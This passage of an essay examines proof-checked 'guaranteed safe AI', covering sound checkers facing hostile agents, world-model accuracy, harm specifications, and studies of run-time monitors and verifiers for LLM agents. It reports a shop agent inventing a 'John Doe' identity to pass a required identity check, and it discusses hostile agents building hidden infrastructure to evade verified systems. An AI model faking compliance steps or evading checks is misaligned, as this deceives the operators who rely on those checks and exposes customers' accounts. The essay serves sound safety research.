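Hostility matters much less if the checker is sound and may refuse a program when it can't decide in time. Such a checker refuses d, so d never runs. Pérez-Acle also tested the program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. None of four sound checkers approved it, and it did nothing forbidden in 100,000 steps. A hostile agent can waste a sound checker's time and get its own work rejected, but it can't get a forbidden program approved unless the checker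 or the rule contains a mistake. If developers reward an agent only for approved programs, it has an incentive to write programs that are easy to check.

### An agent worth having inside a checkable class

Decidability alone is therefore too weak a test. Any agent with fixed limits on its memory, inputs and running time belongs to a decidable class, although checking it might take longer than the age of the universe. The disagreement is about whether a useful general agent can belong to a class that people can check in a practical amount of time.

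Researchers could settle this question by building an agent that does a wide range of valuable work while a sound checker examines every program or action it submits. The checker would have to use a reasonable amount of resources and refuse few submissions. The agent's reasoning could remain unpredictable, because only its submissions would have to be in the checkable class. Verified extensions to the Linux kernel show that this approach works for narrow tasks with short rules. Broader tasks seem more feasible than they did a few years ago, now that AI systems can write long proofs without human help, but nobody has yet demonstrated the approach with a general agent.

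An agent that improves itself would also have to keep improving. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that accepts or rejects such an agent's changes. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the change at step n if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ be the probability that it accepts the change if it is beneficial. The conditions are

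Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, and the second ensures that it accepts infinitely many improvements. A gate that always lets through one unsafe change in 1,000 fails the first condition, because those small risks add up without limit. A sound proof checker meets it because its δₙ is always zero. Whether such a checker also meets the second condition depends on whether the agent can keep finding improvements that it can prove safe.

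The opposite result would be a proof that no useful agent belongs to any class of programs that people can feasibly check. No existing theorem comes close to proving this. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and Gumbau Mezquita includes unrestricted self-modification in the definition of a general agent. A convincing proof would have to start from a task people want done, such as running a power grid or designing medicines, and show that every program able to do it lacks a manageable safety proof. This is much harder than proving that a general checker is impossible, which only requires constructing, for any given checker, one program that it gets wrong. The proof about useful agents would have to cover every program that does the task, including those designed to be easy to check.

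Pérez-Acle suggests studying a single application as a more manageable next step. Researchers would specify exactly which programs an agent may submit, what an observer can see, and which programs the gatekeeper must admit. They could then try to find a suitable list or prove that none exists.

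## Do the model and the specification match the world?

A gatekeeper that admits only programs with valid proofs can still admit harmful ones, because a proof may assume something false about the world, or the rule it establishes may leave out something people care about. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. A proof can show only that the program meets the specification.

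### Systems without complete rules

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued against relying on models of the physical world. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete, explicit rules, and scientists don't have such rules for anything as complicated as a city street or a human body. DNA synthesisers don't come with proofs that they can't make smallpox, nor do drones come with proofs that they can't crash. Dickson infers that such proofs can't be close to practical, because they would be so valuable that someone would already have produced one.

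That inference was stronger in 2024, when writing proofs was slow and expensive. But Dickson's main concern is the model, and a faster prover doesn't make a model more accurate. Dickson points out that structural engineers treat their calculations of what forces a bridge can bear as estimates. For the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to rule out bugs in the onboard software, but the proof didn't cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

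Dickson considers biology even harder. Predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it inside a human body, perhaps for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take around 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. In 2024, Google scientists finished a map of one-millionth of a human brain, which takes up 1.4 million gigabytes.

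Models of society also have to include people's reactions. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, so the modeller can't know in advance whose minds to model. Even a true statement can mislead people when taken out of context. Dickson concludes that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of the world over short periods, and won't cover any of the AI threats that matter most.

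Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection, that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing specific dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't occur.

A simple calculation supports this objection. The chance of harm is at most the chance that the model is wrong plus the chance of harm if the model is right. If experts are 99% confident in the model and the certificate limits the risk to one in 10,000, this upper bound is 1.01%. Making the certificate's limit a hundred times lower would reduce the bound only to 1.0001%, whereas halving the doubt about the model would reduce it to 0.51%.

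Moving the problem can still be useful. Threat modelling also relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them into a model at least lets people criticise them. Once people have tested the model, they can use it to check many agents.

### Narrower questions and wider margins

Omohundro answered both critics in online comments. He agreed that it isn't feasible to verify a large neural network by analysing its weights, which is why his gatekeepers check each proposed action instead.

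Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that nobody had proposed a machine to work out which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesiser would make only those. This is more modest than the scenario in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, in which design software had to prove its output safe for humans.

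Checking a list requires no biology, but the board still has to judge what each sequence does. A list of permitted sequences is also very restrictive. A stretch of 30 DNA letters has about 10¹⁸ possible versions, so almost every new sequence researchers wanted would have to wait for approval. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. This would leave researchers much freer, but it wouldn't stop someone making a virus that nobody has listed. With either list, someone might also be able to order harmless pieces and join them into a dangerous sequence.

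Another reply is that a model can be safe to use without being accurate. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Nora Ammann, defends the use of *over-approximations*, which are models that allow for everything the real system can do and usually more. If nothing the model allows is dangerous, then nothing the real system can do is dangerous either.

Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres a second and can slow down by at least 5 metres a second every second in any wind it may fly in. It then needs at most 10 metres to stop. If its controller takes up to 0.2 seconds to react, the drone travels up to another 2 metres, and its estimate of its position may be off by 3 metres. A margin of 15 metres therefore prevents it from hitting a building, and nobody has to model turbulence. However, the drone can't use streets narrower than 30 metres.

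Engineers rely on margins like this even where the science is well understood. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models of its own field. A critic replied that nobody who knew only quantum theory could predict in detail how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers overbuild their systems to suppress effects they can't model. Both can be right, because overbuilding makes a rough model safe to use if people know roughly how large the missing effects can be. Both sides can therefore cite bridges, which became much safer as theory improved even though the calculations remained estimates.

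Margins are much harder to set for people. One comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, since the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit it. This is a much better objection than the claim in another comment that it is "risible" to think over-approximations could be both sound and informative, which the drone example shows is too sweeping. A model that lets readers do anything after any message would be sound, but it would class every message as unsafe. Developers could restrict the agent to outputs such as numbers and proofs, but they would lose much of what makes a chatbot useful.

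Software that affects other software raises a similar problem. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a supporter of proof-carrying code imagined a program that sends normal requests to a remote database and triggers an unknown bug in it. A proof that the program resists attacks doesn't help, because the program itself causes the damage. Ruling out the damage in advance would require a model of every system that the program might contact.

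Omohundro's general strategy is to verify the infrastructure that agents might attack, in this case the database. This protects each verified system, whatever the agent does. Another participant objected that a hostile agent could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this issue is "potentially huge".

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Ammann's defence also relies on monitors that check, while the agent runs, whether the model still fits the world, because the guarantee holds only while it does. The critic who rejected over-approximations thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but misunderstood the guarantee in calling monitoring "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had one.

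However, a monitor helps only if it can detect the error before the damage happens. A drone can measure a rising wind and land in time, but it may get no warning before a propeller breaks. A proof combined with a monitor therefore protects better against gradual changes that people expected than against sudden, unexpected ones.

Defenders also argue that a developer who releases an agent after only testing it is just as uncertain about how the world will respond, and has no proof of anything. Uncertainty about the world is therefore a good reason to use both tests and proofs, rather than to prefer tests. Hatfield-Dodds, who recommends a portfolio of methods, isn't against formal verification, so the dispute is mostly about how much confidence a certificate deserves.

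Dickson describes the aim of the certificate as a failure rate of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept bounds on the probability of failure. Such a bound is a weaker guarantee than certainty, but it depends just as much on the model.

### Does a definition of harm have to be complete?

A perfect model of the world would still leave people to decide what to forbid. Young argues that no formal specification of harm can be complete. The argument treats the truth about harm as a random variable O with entropy H(O), and the specification as another variable, I. Young's theorem states that if harm is ambiguous or depends on context, so that H(O) > 0, then

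MI(O; I) < H(O),

where MI is mutual information. In words, the specification always contains less than the full information about harm, however much data went into it.

Positive entropy isn't enough to prove this. If O is a fair coin toss and I records the result, both sides equal one bit. In general,

MI(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I),

where H(O | I) is the uncertainty about harm that remains for someone who knows the specification. The strict inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains. Young gets this from the premise that harm is external to the specification, which never fully determines it. The premise is plausible, but it is nearly the same statement as the conclusion.

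Incompleteness also matters less than it seems to, because an incomplete specification can still be safe if all its mistakes are on the side of caution. Young proposes the ratio MI(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned, but the ratio can be higher for a less safe rule. Suppose that 1% of the actions an agent might take are harmful. A cautious rule forbids all of them and an equal number of harmless actions. A lenient rule forbids nine tenths of the harmful actions and no harmless ones. The ratio is 75% for the cautious rule and 86% for the lenient one, but only the cautious rule prevents all the harm.

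*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that an incomplete specification is unsafe only if optimising it can lead to behaviour that people would find unacceptable. If people value three delivery routes at 9, 7 and 0, and the specification scores them at 5, 3 and 1, the agent still picks the best route. But if the agent discovers a fourth route, through a school playground, that the specification scores at 6, the same specification becomes dangerous. The paper assumes a fixed set of possible policies, whereas an open-ended agent keeps finding new ones.

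*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information a specified objective must share with the true objective for an agent that optimises the specified one to do well on the true one. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that it is bad to burn down a house reveals nothing about whether it is bad to burn down a school. Real values have far more structure, so a much shorter specification may be enough.

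Even a precise definition can be hard to apply. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines harm in terms of cause and effect, and proves that deciding whether an event harmed someone is intractable in the worst case, where the time required probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. The paper predicts that symmetries will make many large cases, such as policy decisions, far easier.

Safety engineers usually avoid the general concept of harm. Young gives medicine as an example of a field that hasn't fully specified harm after millennia of effort. But a medical *safety case*, a structured argument that a product is safe enough to use, would normally name specific patient outcomes, and the car industry has scales of injury severity. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind's safety case for offering nothing comparable.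 The safety case gives examples of severe harm, such as cyberoffence and self-proliferation, but no formal definition or classification. DeepMind has argued elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. That is reasonable, but until someone decides, there is no definite property to prove.

### Agreeing on many values

Deciding as a society means reaching agreement, which has costs of its own. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) proves lower bounds on the communication required. N agents, who may be people or AI systems, exchange messages about M objectives until their expectations about each one differ by at most ε, with high probability. Even if all of them are perfectly rational, cooperative and able to compute anything, in the worst case they need at least on the order of

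MN² log(1/ε)

bits.

For 1,000 values, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, this formula gives less than a gigabyte, ignoring constant factors, so it doesn't by itself establish Nayebi's conclusion that aligning AI systems with all human values is intractable. The difficulty comes from D, the number of situations on which the values may depend. In Nayebi's extreme example, each situation needs its own objective, and 100 yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish about 10³⁰ situations. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the bound grows in proportion to D. For agents with limited computing power, which learn about situations by sampling them, it can grow exponentially with D, because rare cases seldom appear in the samples.

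In these worst cases, the right answer in one situation reveals little about the right answer in others. They don't prevent people from agreeing on a few simple prohibitions. Nayebi advises keeping the set of values small and proposes five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. With this ordering, no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. Nayebi defines all five mathematically within a simplified game between a person and an agent, so someone still has to show that the definitions apply in the real world.

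### Evidence from language model agents

Researchers have started to measure how well specifications and monitors work in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents built on language models and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. It rates the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low", since most of these rest on one or two studies in narrow settings.

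In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked AI models to translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or painting tiles, into a formal planning language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% matched the original task. The best model, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, reached 34.2%.

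These figures probably overstate how often the models misunderstood the goal. The models often added object types that the task's definitions didn't include, and their scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. The models also date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. Still, Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

A well-formed mistake is dangerous because the proof checker can't detect it. Suppose a translator turns "pay a refund only if a manager approves it" into "if a manager approves a refund, pay it". An agent that pays every refund without asking anyone satisfies the second rule, and a verifier would correctly certify that it does.

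The main figures for run-time monitoring come from *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025). Its monitor uses records of an agent's behaviour to learn how often each kind of state leads to another. It then estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if this chance falls too low. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without raising false alarms. With household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. The agents still completed 80.4% as many tasks as they did without the monitor, a figure that Dantas and colleagues mistakenly present as the completion rate itself. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but left more tasks unfinished.

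Wang and colleagues also analyse how much data the monitor needs for its learned model to be close to the agent's true behaviour. This analysis is useful only if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the records, which an open-ended agent won't. Experts must also define the unsafe states in advance. Dantas and colleagues find that run-time monitors give guarantees for only one step or a short stretch ahead, and that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

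*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether blocking unsafe actions leads to safely completed tasks. Agents built on two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, served customers of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. In some versions, the same model also acted as a verifier that could reject an action and ask for another. With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of unsafe actions. But in every setting, agents with a verifier completed at most 5.3% of their tasks without breaking a rule.

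The original figures don't show that enforcement reduces safe success, though Dantas and colleagues list this result as evidence that it does. Without a verifier, the agents safely completed between 0 and 2.6% of tasks, and adding one never lowered the average in any setting. The agents weren't very good at the tasks, completing less than 30% even when rule-breaking didn't count against them. The verifier did at least double the amount of text that the models processed.

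The study shows more clearly how an agent can carry out the steps a rule requires without serving its purpose. The shop's agents had to confirm a customer's identity before changing an order. When one customer did not want to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated system accepted this, and the agent gained access to an account. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's sessions in the shop. This is hard to reconcile with a 94.1% interception rate, unless the verifier usually failed to flag invented identifiers as violations.

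Sah and colleagues propose checking that every identifier an agent uses has already appeared in the session. A verified framework could enforce this rule because it depends only on the session record, not on what the record means. The check would have stopped the agent from inventing John Doe, but it would not stop a customer from giving someone else's name.

An agent can still finish its task when one of its actions is blocked. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model produce a compliant action instead of only rejecting a bad one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with a set of rules from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that once people have stated rules correctly, a system can enforce them without reducing task completion.

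### Comparing certified bounds with real failures

None of these experiments compares a certified bound with what happens in the world. The most direct way to settle the dispute over models would be to deploy certified systems and record how often they fail. Suppose the certificates put the risk of failure at no more than one in 10,000 per system per day. If 1,000 systems run for 30 days without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit, provided the systems fail independently. If ten of them fail, the certificates are almost certainly wrong, because a rate within the limit would produce ten or more failures in fewer than one in 900 trials.

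The systems also have to stay the same during the test. If an agent rewrites itself every week, a month of records covers at least four different agents and is weaker evidence about the next one. When failures would be catastrophic, waiting to observe them is unacceptable.

People can test many of a model's predictions without a disaster. An over-approximation should include everything that can happen, so a single observation outside it refutes it. The drone's model fails as soon as one drone brakes less sharply than the model allows, even if the drone hits nothing. A thousand drones that each brake a hundred times a day would provide three million tests in a month. If these tests never refuted the model, even in unusual weather, Dickson's objection would be much weaker for drones, though it would still apply in full to viruses and political speeches.

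Counting failures also requires recognising them, which is difficult. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) review research on AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers, and find that researchers rarely measure whether a program that works in simulation also works in reality. In one benchmark, the best of 13 AI judges had an average accuracy of 77% across successful and failed attempts. If a judge mistook 23% of successes for failures, 10,000 successful runs would produce about 2,300 false reports of failure, far too many to test a limit of one failure in 10,000. In another study, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success test that contradicted the task or demanded something the instructions hadn't mentioned.

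The records would also have to include harm that the specification doesn't cover. A drone that stays 15 metres from every building might still film people through their bedroom windows without violating its certificate.
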